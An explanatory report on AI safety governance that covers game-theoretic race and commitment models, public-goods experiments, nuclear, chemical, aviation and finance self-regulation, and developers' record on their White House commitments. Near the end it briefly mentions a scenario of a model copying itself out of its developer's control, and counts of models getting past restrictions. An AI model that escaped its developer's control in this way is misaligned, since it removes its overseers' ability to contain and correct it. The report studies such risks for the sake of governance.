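In the model, punishment slows a player down. In one version, the other player punishes and also loses some speed. In another, an outside institution such as the European Union punishes, which doesn't slow the other player. Han and colleagues compared a rule that punishes all unsafe behaviour with one under which two players can agree beforehand to be safe and only a player who breaks the agreement can be punished. Under the second rule, a player who refuses to commit can act unsafely without being punished.

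Some players take advantage of this freedom, and others commit and then cheat. The strategy that makes commitments work is to offer to commit, act safely if the other player commits too, punish cheating, and act unsafely towards anyone who refuses to commit.

| Region | Best for the two players | If punishment covers all unsafe behaviour | If punishment covers only broken commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
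| Low risk | Both unsafe | Cheap, effective punishment makes players too cautious | Players who openly refuse to commit prevail |
| Middle | Both safe | Much unsafe behaviour remains if punishing is expensive | Unsafe behaviour is less common |
| High risk | Both safe | Players are mostly safe | Players are mostly safe |

Commitments help in the middle region because a player who refuses to commit can no longer exploit a safe opponent. At a risk of 60%, a player who refuses and meets a conditional player earns only 30.8, because both then act unsafely. Two players who commit and keep their word earn 51 each, less any cost of making the commitment. The results were similar when an institution did the punishing. When Han and colleagues weakened the institution's sanctions, it suppressed less of the useful risk-taking in the low-risk region but also prevented less of the harmful risk-taking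 in the middle region.

When punishing slowed the punisher as much as it slowed the cheat, some players who broke their promises survived in the population, so promises were not a substitute for effective punishment.

Joining is the only voluntary part of what Han and colleagues call voluntary commitments. A player who joins consents to an authority that can sanction it for breaking its commitment, which makes the arrangement much stronger than a pledge that a company can drop at will.

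The main advantage of such a scheme is that a regulator does not need to know how dangerous the technology is. Regulators often learn this only after many people have adopted a product, when it may be too late to control it. In the model, players tend to commit when the benefits of safety outweigh the drawbacks and to refuse otherwise.

This argument depends on who bears the harm. In the model, a disaster wipes out the unsafe player's own gains and hurts nobody else. At a risk of 20%, two unsafe players together earn about 21 more per round than two safe ones. That advantage would disappear if their disasters also did an average of 21 in harm to the public per round. Two unsafe players finish in about 67 rounds, so if there were a 20% chance of a single disaster in that time, the advantage would disappear once the disaster's harm to the public reached about 7,000, or 70% of the prize. If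 a technology might cause a catastrophe, there may be very few cases in which a regulator should leave developers free to refuse.

### Costs, thresholds and the size of the group

Han and colleagues' players meet in pairs, so refusing to commit immediately affects how the other player behaves. In a larger group, one member's choice matters less. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) models groups of AI researchers who decide whether to follow ethical guidelines that nobody enforces.

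Each member starts with 1 and gives up a fraction of it to follow the guidelines. Everyone in the group faces a further loss only if too few members follow them. The expected loss is the probability of that loss multiplied by its size. LaCroix and Mohseni varied all these quantities. Suppose members give up 0.1 to follow the guidelines, the expected loss is 0.5, and at least half of the group must comply to avoid it.

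In a group that succeeds, members who comply end up with 0.9 and the others with 1. In a group that fails, they end up with 0.4 and 0.5, so those who ignore the guidelines do better within any one group. A member gains by complying only when that decision takes the group over the threshold, which gives the member 0.9 instead of 0.5. Complying is therefore worthwhile if the probability of being decisive, multiplied by the 0.5 gained from success, is greater than the 0.1 lost by complying.

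Suppose half of all researchers comply. In a group of five, a member is decisive if exactly two of the other four comply, which has a probability of 37.5%. The expected benefit of complying is 0.19, which is more than the cost. In a group of 19, the probability that exactly nine of the other 18 comply is only 18.5%, so the expected benefit is 0.09, which is less than the cost.

LaCroix and Mohseni simulated a population of 100 people in groups of up to 20. As in the race model, people tended to copy those who earned more. Cooperation was more likely to spread when cooperators gave up less, when groups were smaller, when success required fewer cooperators, and when people expected a larger loss from failure. People respond to the loss they perceive, so a group that underestimates a danger may fail to cooperate even when the danger is large.

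Low costs did not guarantee success. Under many conditions, the population had two stable states: one in which nearly everyone ignored the guidelines and one in which only some people did. A population could spend most of its time in the first, worse state. In the example, complying is no longer worthwhile if only a fifth of researchers do it, because the probability of being decisive in a group of five falls to about 15%. A new agreement may therefore need many committed members from the start.

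LaCroix and Mohseni also argue that participation should be voluntary, because people inclined to cooperate will do better if they can choose one another as partners, and others will then copy them. They inferred this from the success of small groups, in which cooperators also benefit more from their own behaviour, and did not simulate partner choice itself. They recommend starting with a few modest requirements, since people who would accept each of several rules separately may reject the whole package.

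Frontier AI has few developers, but small size helps much less than in these results when a single defector can ruin the outcome. Each group in the model suffers only from its own failures, whereas if three of five developers agree to be careful, they are still exposed to an accident at either of the other two. The relevant group therefore includes every company capable of causing the disaster, and all of them may need to cooperate. With a group of five, a threshold of five and the same costs as before, complying is worthwhile only if each of the other four is at least 67% likely to comply.

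### A deal that enforces itself

Two rivals may sometimes be able to restrain a race without an outside enforcer. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft hosted by the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states trying to develop a transformative AI system. The winner gains a lasting advantage and the loser suffers lasting harm. Each state's research also causes occasional accidents that hurt both states.

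In the proposed deal, the leader regularly shares some of its older discoveries, and the follower stops its own research. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The leader no longer risks being overtaken, the follower gets technology without paying for research, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting.

Whether the deal holds depends on how far the follower is behind the leader. In one of the draft's numerical examples, both states prefer to cooperate when the follower is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, its chance of winning is good enough that it keeps racing. If it is three or more behind, the leader has too little to fear and stops sharing its discoveries. Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach, because a leader with more to lose will share to remove even a fairly small threat.

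Stafford and Trager found that paying the follower to stay out of the race sometimes fails where sharing technology works. While it is being paid, the follower drops further behind, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. A follower that foresees this will not accept the money. Sharing technology keeps the gap roughly constant, so the follower can still threaten to race. Some deals survived even when one state could not observe whether the other was complying, particularly if the breakthrough seemed far off.

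These self-enforcing deals need two states with a suitable gap between them in the race. If a third state could enter, or if the gap suddenly changed, the threat that supports the deal might no longer work.

### What people choose in experiments

Most experiments on this question use a public goods game. Members of a group decide how much of their money to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among them, whether or not they contributed. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each member earns more by contributing nothing. Without punishment, contributions usually fall as the game goes on.

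In a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, published in *Science*, people could choose between a group with sanctions and one without. The 84 participants played in seven sets of 12, for 30 rounds. After each round they saw what the others had earned and could switch groups. In the group with sanctions, members could pay to reduce the earnings of people who had contributed little, and could also reward those who had contributed more.

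Most participants at first chose the group without sanctions. Contributions there fell almost to zero, while contributions in the group with sanctions rose until nearly everyone was cooperating fully. According to the paper's abstract, quoted in Giberson (2006), "the entire population migrates successively to the sanctioning institution". *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, a replication with 1,008 participants in seven laboratories, reports that the original finding held up.

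The result suggests that people's first reaction to an institution does not reliably predict whether they will accept it after they have seen it work. But frontier developers would have much more trouble comparing institutions. The participants could see how both groups were doing and switch at the next round, while a developer cannot watch one AI industry with a regulator and another without one, and cannot easily leave a regulator it dislikes.

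The experiment also left out the main temptation to stay outside a safety body, which is that a developer can benefit from the members' caution without joining. Participants who stayed in the group without sanctions got nothing from the other group's contributions.

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, included this temptation in their experiment. Participants played 20 rounds in groups of four. In each round, they first said whether they were willing to join an organisation that would punish any member who did not contribute everything. Those who were willing learned how many others were, then voted on whether to set it up. This required a unanimous vote, and the members shared the cost. Finally, everyone chose how much to contribute. People who had stayed outside still received their share of the pot, and the organisation could not punish them.

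Suppose each of the four people has 20 points, every point in the pot returns 0.4 points to each of them, and the organisation costs 2 points. If nobody contributes, everyone keeps 20. The table shows what people earn if the members contribute everything and the outsiders contribute nothing.

| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.0 | 36.0 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44.0 |
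| 4 | 31.5 | – |

Members would lose by forming an organisation of two but gain a little by forming one of three. If everyone cares only about their own earnings, theory predicts an organisation of exactly three, with the fourth person staying outside and earning almost twice as much as each member. No member can earn more by leaving, because the organisation would then collapse.

The participants mostly rejected this outcome. By the final rounds, between 70% and 100% of groups had set up an organisation, and about three-quarters of all the organisations they formed included everyone. People often voted down smaller ones, even when members would have earned more than with no organisation. Groups that could set one up made higher and more stable contributions than groups that could not, and they earned more even after paying for the organisation.

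Kosfeld and colleagues explain the refusals by a dislike of unequal outcomes. Concern for fairness helped groups achieve full membership, but it also made failure more likely than the theory predicts, because people gave up real gains rather than let someone else benefit for free. Kosfeld and colleagues compare this with the Kyoto Protocol. The United States' withdrawal from that climate treaty led some people in other countries to question whether their own governments should stick to it. If a rival refused to join a safety body, the other leading AI developers might likewise decide not to set it up, even though they would be better off with it.

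### Punishment by peers or by a paid authority

The participants in the 2006 experiment punished one another. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) let people choose between punishing one another and paying for a central authority, the "police".

Participants played in groups of five. In each round, a player could stay out of the game and receive €0.40, or enter it and contribute either €0.50 or nothing. The experimenter multiplied the pot by 3.1 and divided it among the players who had entered. If all five contributed and nobody paid for punishment, each gained €1.05.

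Players who wanted to punish others directly waited to see who had contributed, then paid €0.50 for each person they fined €1. Players who preferred the police paid a fixed tax of €0.50 before seeing the contributions, whether or not there was anyone to punish. Each person who failed to contribute lost €1 for every player who paid this tax.

The main game had 25 rounds. In the first ten, fines applied only to people who did not contribute. After that, they also applied to people who contributed but did not pay for punishment. This change was meant to deal with people who rely on others to punish.

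Eight groups had both direct punishment and the police. In the first ten rounds they made little use of either, though slightly more of the police. Support for the police rose sharply once people who did not pay for punishment could also be fined. On average, a majority of the group paid the tax in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and direct punishment almost disappeared. Six other groups had only the police. Their members rarely paid for it at first, but after the change, more contributed to the pot and fewer defected.

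The change that made cooperation stable also reduced average earnings by about a third. In groups that had only the police, players then earned about €0.51 per round, not much more than the €0.40 they could have had by staying out. Earnings were this low because each player gets only €0.55 (€1.05 − €0.50) when all five contribute and pay the tax. Traulsen and colleagues had deliberately made the police inefficient to see whether people would choose stability over higher earnings.

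The experiment is better evidence about how an authority survives than about what people prefer, which is the subject of the paper's title. Support for the police was weak until the rules punished people who did not pay for them. After that, anyone who stopped paying alone would lose money, even though the group would have been better off if everyone had stopped. A safety body that can compel its members to fund it might last in the same way, whether or not it is worth what it costs them.

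Every group also experienced the change at the same point, so practice may account for some of the effect. Practice is unlikely to explain all of it, because six groups that had only direct punishment showed no significant change at that point.

Central punishment may have another advantage over punishment by rivals. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter found in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* that participants in public goods experiments often punished people who had cooperated. If developers could penalise one another directly, some might do so to slow a competitor. A central body would have less reason to do this, provided no competitor controlled it.

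### From small groups to frontier developers

Participants in these experiments generally had the same money and the same options, whereas frontier developers differ in size, wealth and distance from the next breakthrough. In the first example, a fine of 7 was enough to deter a company that could earn 14 by defecting alone. A market leader that could earn 20 that way would still have 13 after the fine, more than the 10 it gets by cooperating. A uniform penalty may therefore deter smaller companies but not the leader.

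Companies may also care less about fairness than experimental participants do. Managers answer to shareholders, who might prefer a profitable but unequal arrangement to none. If so, the theory that failed to predict the behaviour of Kosfeld and colleagues' participants might work better for developers, and a safety body might form with only some developers as members. We cannot tell from the experiments whether developers are more likely to behave as the theory predicts or as the participants did.

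A more serious difference is that a developer can conceal a skipped test or a failure. The experimenters knew exactly what each person had contributed, so fines for failing to contribute reached the right people. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025), a more recent model of competition between AI developers, tries to allow for hidden behaviour by assuming that audits detect a developer that is breaking the rules 80% of the time. In the model, developers who share information also gain more as others share too. Young argues that cooperation can last if shared knowledge is valuable enough, verification is affordable and punishments are credible. However, the proof is only a sketch, and it relies on a theorem about games in which everyone can observe everyone else's behaviour perfectly, so it doesn't show that an 80% detection rate is enough.

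The first example shows roughly how likely detection has to be. Suppose there is no fine, but the companies play repeatedly, and if one catches the other defecting, both defect from then on. A company that defects gains 4 immediately and risks losing 10 in every later round. If it values each round half as much as the one before, it has no incentive to defect as long as the probability of detection is at least 40%. The less a company values the future, the stronger the monitoring has to be.

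Wrongful fines might also discourage careful companies from joining. If a safety body wrongly fined each honest member 7 in one round out of ten, each would lose an average of 0.7 per round. Raising the fine would deter more cheating but also increase this loss. Better detection avoids the trade-off if it catches more cheats without accusing more honest members.

All of this assumes there will be another round. Even with perfect detection, a company in the example must value the next round at least 29% as much as the present one for cooperation to last. If a developer thinks there is a 75% chance that somebody will make a decisive breakthrough before the next round, ending the competition, it values that round at most 25% as much and should defect. In Stafford and Trager's model, too, nobody can act after the breakthrough. Their deal survives partly because the states do not know which discovery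 will bring it about. If both could see the breakthrough coming, the threat to resume the race would not deter defection just before it.

Punishment afterwards is less useful when the harm could be catastrophic, because the company responsible may be unable to pay for the damage, which may also be irreparable. The punishments in Han and colleagues' model slow a player during the race, before it can win the prize or cause a disaster. To do the same, a safety body would need the power to delay a training run or a release when it found a violation. The volunteers in the experiments gave no one that much power over them and accepted at most a fine of a few euros.

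## What other industries chose, and how it worked

Companies in some industries have accepted far more control over themselves than the volunteers in these experiments did. American nuclear operators let people from other companies' plants inspect their reactors, and stockbrokers answer to a private body that can end their careers. Chemical companies chose a code without penalties. American aviation has a system that protects people who report their own mistakes.

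### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within six months, industry leaders had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011). In a transcript held by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), one of INPO's leaders recalls that the industry "had equated safety with compliance with regulation".

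The government did not order any of this. The presidential commission that investigated the accident endorsed INPO only afterwards, as a possible way to set standards and evaluate plants (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026).

The founders thought one more accident anywhere could ruin every nuclear company. They also had a direct financial reason to care about each other's plants. Devanney, whose blog is scathing about the NRC, points out that the Price-Anderson Act had in effect made the operators insure one another.

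INPO evaluates every American nuclear plant about once every two years. A team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants spends two weeks watching how the site works, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* says a whole inspection takes five to six weeks, and counts 104 reactors at 66 sites, run by 26 utilities. The NRC's chair told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026).

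Membership is voluntary, but every utility with a nuclear plant belongs. INPO's power over them comes largely from other organisations. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox's study of the chemical industry, reports that INPO has twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC. The NRC then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Insurers also refer to INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

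In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on more than a hundred interviews, Rees describes a dramatic improvement in how the industry ran its plants and identifies INPO as a powerful force behind it. Camacho reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive told him that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Avoiding shutdowns therefore offset some of the operators' inspection costs, which made the arrangement easier to maintain.

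It is harder to show that INPO prevented accidents. Wallace counts 400 reactor-years without a major event before Three Mile Island, and American reactors have since run for very roughly 4,000 more without another. If the risk had never changed, the chance of the single accident falling in the first 400 would be only about one in eleven. But the industry founded INPO because of the accident, so the period before INPO was bound to contain one. Government also tightened its rules and enforcement after 1979, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes. And every utility joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with.

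INPO is now having trouble recruiting newcomers. Camacho found in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early for the company to commit fully because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. In July, TerraPower, which was not in the pilot, became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO as a full member.

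The NRC plans to conduct fewer inspections, and its chair has justified this by citing the strength of the industry's safety culture. But if operators cooperate with INPO partly because they fear the NRC, fewer inspections could weaken the self-policing the NRC is relying on.

### Chemicals: a code without penalties

The chemical industry had a similar motive. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so one company's carelessness hurt the reputation of the rest.

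In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, adopted the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership. The programme has ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes specify actions rather than results. For example, one requires "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

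Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by their chief executive. No outsider had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never done so. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, made it risky for the association to impose penalties.

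Scholars disagreed about whether such a programme could work. Some expected members to improve because they would feel shame in front of their peers, adopt new values and learn better methods from one another. Others expected opportunism, because dirty companies might join to hide among clean ones (adverse selection) and members might sign the code without carrying it out (moral hazard). Cunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994) had already identified collective action problems in the programme.

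King and Lenox tested these predictions with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories must report their emissions. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, so they could see what happened before and after the programme began. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

They counted emissions of 246 chemicals and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. A pound of a very dangerous chemical could count 5,000 times as much as a pound of a fairly harmless one. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit each year, and scored each facility by how far it was above or below that amount. A company's score was the average for its facilities, weighted by size. A company counted as improving if its score fell from one year to the next.

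When the programme began, members were dirtier than other companies in the same line of business, and they tended to work in dirtier lines of business. They were also larger and better known, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. After 1990, they improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was statistically significant but small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of companies' annual improvement.

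King and Lenox also compared the periods before and after the programme began, this time using each company's total emissions. The annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members, after allowing for other differences between companies.

These results do not prove that Responsible Care made its members worse. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test has little statistical power because few companies joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, or had fewer cheap improvements left to make. King and Lenox are more confident that the programme did not make members improve faster than non-members.

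The programme may still have helped, despite that finding. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have pressed companies outside it to improve by drawing attention to them. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate the programme's benefit.

They also suggest why the industry might have been content with weak rules. Fishermen who overfish lose their own catch, whereas a chemical company that pollutes suffers mainly through its reputation. A trade association can protect that reputation by changing what people believe, without reducing pollution.

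The American Petroleum Institute had a related conflict of interest, because it was the oil industry's main lobbying group and also wrote safety standards, many of which the government adopted as regulations. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, industry officials told the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling that these standards had come to represent the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could already meet. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places. INPO, by contrast, does not lobby for the nuclear industry, according to Wallace.

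Responsible Care later became stricter. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the programme responded to the research by saying that a new management system had replaced the codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party verification. Basta later called the move to compulsory compliance and auditing "remarkable". King and Lenox's data stop in 1996, so their results apply only to the earlier version, which had no outside checks.

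### Aviation: protection for people who report

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain several weeks earlier (Jackman, 2016, *NASA's ASRS Marking 40 Years*). United had reported the incident. According to AOPA's *Secret is safe*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, said it did not know what to do with the information.

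The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots who had broken a rule had a reason not to report it to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has received and analysed the reports since 1976. The FAA pays for this Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), but NASA runs it and has no power to discipline pilots.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anybody else who sees a problem. NASA keeps the reports confidential and hides details that could identify people. For example, many published reports use the fictitious name "Airport ZZZ". According to Hooey's *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2021), NASA uses the reports to find weaknesses in the aviation system and shares what it learns with the people who fly, maintain and direct aircraft.

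The FAA also gives limited immunity to people who report, so they can avoid a penalty for breaking a rule unintentionally. The immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or cases that show someone is unfit for the job, and people with a record of violations may not qualify. AOPA says some pilots report out of concern for safety and others for the immunity.

In Lake's terms, ASRS reduces opportunism by making it safer to admit a failure, while most institutions do so by making it riskier to hide one. But a promise of immunity only matters to pilots who have reason to fear punishment, so this voluntary system depends on a regulator that can take away licences.

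We know less about how much safer ASRS has made flying. The oil spill commission reports that major airline accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew at least tenfold. But ASRS did not exist for the first two decades of that improvement, and aircraft design and government oversight also changed. Counting reports does not settle the question either, because pilots may send in more of them when flying becomes more dangerous or when they come to trust the system more. ASRS was designed to find hazards, and a single good report can reveal one even if nobody knows how many similar incidents went unreported.

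### Finance: a private body with public powers

Congress authorised self-regulatory associations for brokers in 1938, after the crash of 1929 and the scandals that followed it. FINRA, which polices American brokers, took its present form in 2007, when the brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

Brokers generally cannot do business without joining a self-regulatory body such as FINRA, so FINRA can threaten them with expulsion as well as fines. The SEC supervises FINRA, approves most changes to its rules, and can review its penalties.

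The main doubt about FINRA is whether a body funded by the industry can be independent of it. The Council on Foreign Relations compares AI companies that pay for their own evaluation with the companies that paid agencies to rate their debt before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to prevent this kind of problem by requiring its board to have more public members than industry members. Critics worry about "composition drift", in which public members acquire interests that shift the board's attention away from the public.

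FINRA's power to compel brokers is easier to show than its effect on their honesty. Because membership is compulsory, there are no ordinary brokers outside the system to compare with its members. Its fine totals are also ambiguous, since a year of heavy fines might mean more fraud or more diligent examiners.

### What separated the stronger schemes from the weaker one

| | INPO | Responsible Care, to 1996 | ASRS | FINRA |
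|---|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | Three Mile Island | Bhopal and falling public trust | A crash that followed an unused warning | The 1929 crash and later scandals |
| Who takes part | Every nuclear utility | Members of the trade association | Individuals who choose to report | Nearly all brokers who deal with the public |
| What it can do to them | Inspect them and pass its findings to the regulator | Press them to improve, or expel them | Nothing | Examine, fine, suspend or expel them |
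| Government behind it | The NRC, which can close a plant | None with a role in the programme | The FAA, which grants the immunity | The SEC, which supervises it |
| Evidence on results | Fewer unplanned shutdowns, but no comparison group | Members improved no faster than non-members | Hazards identified, but its effect on accidents is unclear | Extensive enforcement, but its effect on honesty is unclear |

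INPO and Responsible Care both came from industries that had been frightened by a disaster or scandal, so such a shock does not explain the difference between them. Nash found that American trade associations imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public thought were unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. A threat to its reputation may lead an industry to create a scheme, but it doesn't ensure that the scheme will work.

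Unlike Responsible Care in its early years, INPO had outside inspectors and a regulator that could act on what they found. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and gain nothing by favouring or harming it. A regulator that relies on companies' own reports may not know whom to punish, and companies may never fix the problems inspectors find if the inspectors have no one to report them to.

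Sanctions may not be the only reason INPO worked. It also had far fewer members, and regulation shielded utilities from much of the competition that chemical companies faced. King and Lenox acknowledge both points. With so few cases, we cannot tell how much each difference mattered.

The oil spill commission faced this question when it recommended that oil companies create something like INPO. Its reasons, as summarised in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, were that both industries depend on government permission to operate and that private companies in both have more expertise than a regulator could match. But there are many more oil companies, they use more varied technology, and they worry about revealing it to competitors. The commission therefore described self-policing as a supplement to government enforcement in its testimony to the House Natural Resources Committee.

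ASRS shows that penalties don't suit every task. It was set up to learn about mistakes that may have had only one witness, who would be less likely to report them if doing so could bring a penalty. An AI safety body might need both to protect engineers who report accidental failures and to penalize companies that hide them.

### How far these lessons apply to AI

Frontier AI has fewer leading companies than nuclear power has operators, which should make it easier to monitor them all. But AI developers compete much more directly, and an inspector on loan from a rival could learn valuable secrets. Competitors could still cooperate if inspections were narrow enough. Reliabilityweb reports that a manager from one of two competing power companies, Exelon and Entergy, spent a week advising operators at a plant run by the other. An AI body could go further and employ permanent examiners, who would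 study how a company contains and monitors its models but not how it trains them. To avoid antitrust trouble, it could leave penalties to a regulator, as INPO does.

AI also changes much faster than reactors do, so a visit every two years would miss several generations of models. INPO's practice of monitoring operating data continuously between visits would partly address this. Examiners could also judge how well a company detects and corrects failures, since that may change more slowly than its models.

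Nuclear power and similar fields learned to coordinate over decades and through accidents. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that there may not be time for this with AI, since failures could be more severe and leave less time to respond. He proposes that a public authority write scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a company's control, and that developers, cloud providers and government agencies state in advance what they would do. Some could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. Writing these plans would expose gaps before an emergency, but companies might not follow plans they had written for a different crisis.

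A more serious difference is that AI has no agreed measure of safety. The Council on Foreign Relations says there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Tests stop being informative when models reach top marks, and developers often don't report how uncertain the results are. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a law already required factories to report their emissions. They warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

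However, a safety body can start without a complete measure of safety. The Toxic Release Inventory measured only what a factory released, not how safe the factory was. An AI body could likewise begin with things it can count, such as how often models get past their restrictions and how long companies take to notice. Every company would have to use the same definitions, and someone outside the companies would have to check the figures. Otherwise, a developer that looked harder for failures would appear more dangerous than a careless one. The same distortion may have affected King and Lenox's results. The Council on Foreign Relations recommends that AI companies not fund the writing of standards, to keep the standards from sinking to the level every company already meets.

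All four American schemes also operated under a government with jurisdiction over nearly everyone who mattered. A nuclear plant in Ohio cannot move abroad to avoid inspection, but a foreign AI developer could ignore an American body and gain ground on that body's members while they waited for approval. The American government has some leverage, because it can require foreign companies to meet the same conditions before they sell in the United States. That would not stop a foreign government from using a model at home, or a company from publishing a model's weights.

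Nuclear power shows that technical cooperation can cross political divides. INPO works with plants in China, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, among other countries, according to Nuclear News. But it has no American regulator to call on there, so it is likely to have less power over a badly run plant. The Council on Foreign Relations expects allied governments to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body set international standards, and warns that such a body would be a prime target for spies.

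If no regulator is ready to punish AI developers, insurers might provide some of the discipline, as they do in nuclear power. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has reason to inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) examines when this outweighs moral hazard, the tendency of insured companies to take less care because someone else will pay. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks insurers could do the most good with catastrophic accidents, where a developer's own assets may be too small to cover the damage and its founders may be overconfident.

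Trout favours a single specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own jointly. Each developer would then lose money if another had an accident, much as nuclear operators do under the Price-Anderson Act. Trout does not expect developers to set this up by themselves. He thinks government would have to make the insurance compulsory and stop each developer from insuring itself through a company it owns, since such an insurer would have little reason to be strict.

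## How far developers have kept their voluntary promises

Lake's rule depends on how likely partners are to behave opportunistically. The worked example used an invented probability of 30% for a voluntary arrangement. Researchers have checked whether frontier developers kept some of the safety promises they have made publicly since 2023, and their findings provide some evidence about the real probability.

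### What the companies promised

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous capabilities, which is known as red-teaming;
- share information about risks with governments and other companies;
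- protect unreleased model weights;
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways to identify AI-generated sound and images;
- report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety;
- do research on risks to society;
- apply AI to major social problems and help people learn about it.

The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any on the market at the time. Read literally, it did not cover a new model that was no better than OpenAI's GPT-4. The September text covered a company's models that were more powerful than its previous best.

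Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that nobody set up a way to monitor the commitments or report progress to the public. The commitments also carried no penalties. A company that broke them risked bad publicity and, at most, action by the Federal Trade Commission under general consumer law.

The next major set of promises was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed in Seoul in May 2024 at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, the signatories included the large American developers, G42 from the Middle East, and Naver, Samsung and Zhipu (now Z.ai) from Asia. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

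The signatories made voluntary commitments too. They promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would measure their models' risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate its risks, according to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*.

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute this access by late April 2024.

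### Scores against the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They looked for evidence in documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. For example, a company scored 1 for "empowering" its trust and safety team if it identified such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

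Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Since companies earned about half the available points, two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The scores therefore depend a good deal on judgment, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to vague wording in the commitments.

Developers scored 53% on average for keeping their voluntary promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%, although it had signed only a few months before evidence collection ended.

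| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Identify AI-generated sound and images | 92% of points on average |
| Reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities | 34% of points on average |
| Protect model weights | 17% of points on average |
| Red-team for every risk listed in the text | 2 of 16 companies |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 of 16 companies |
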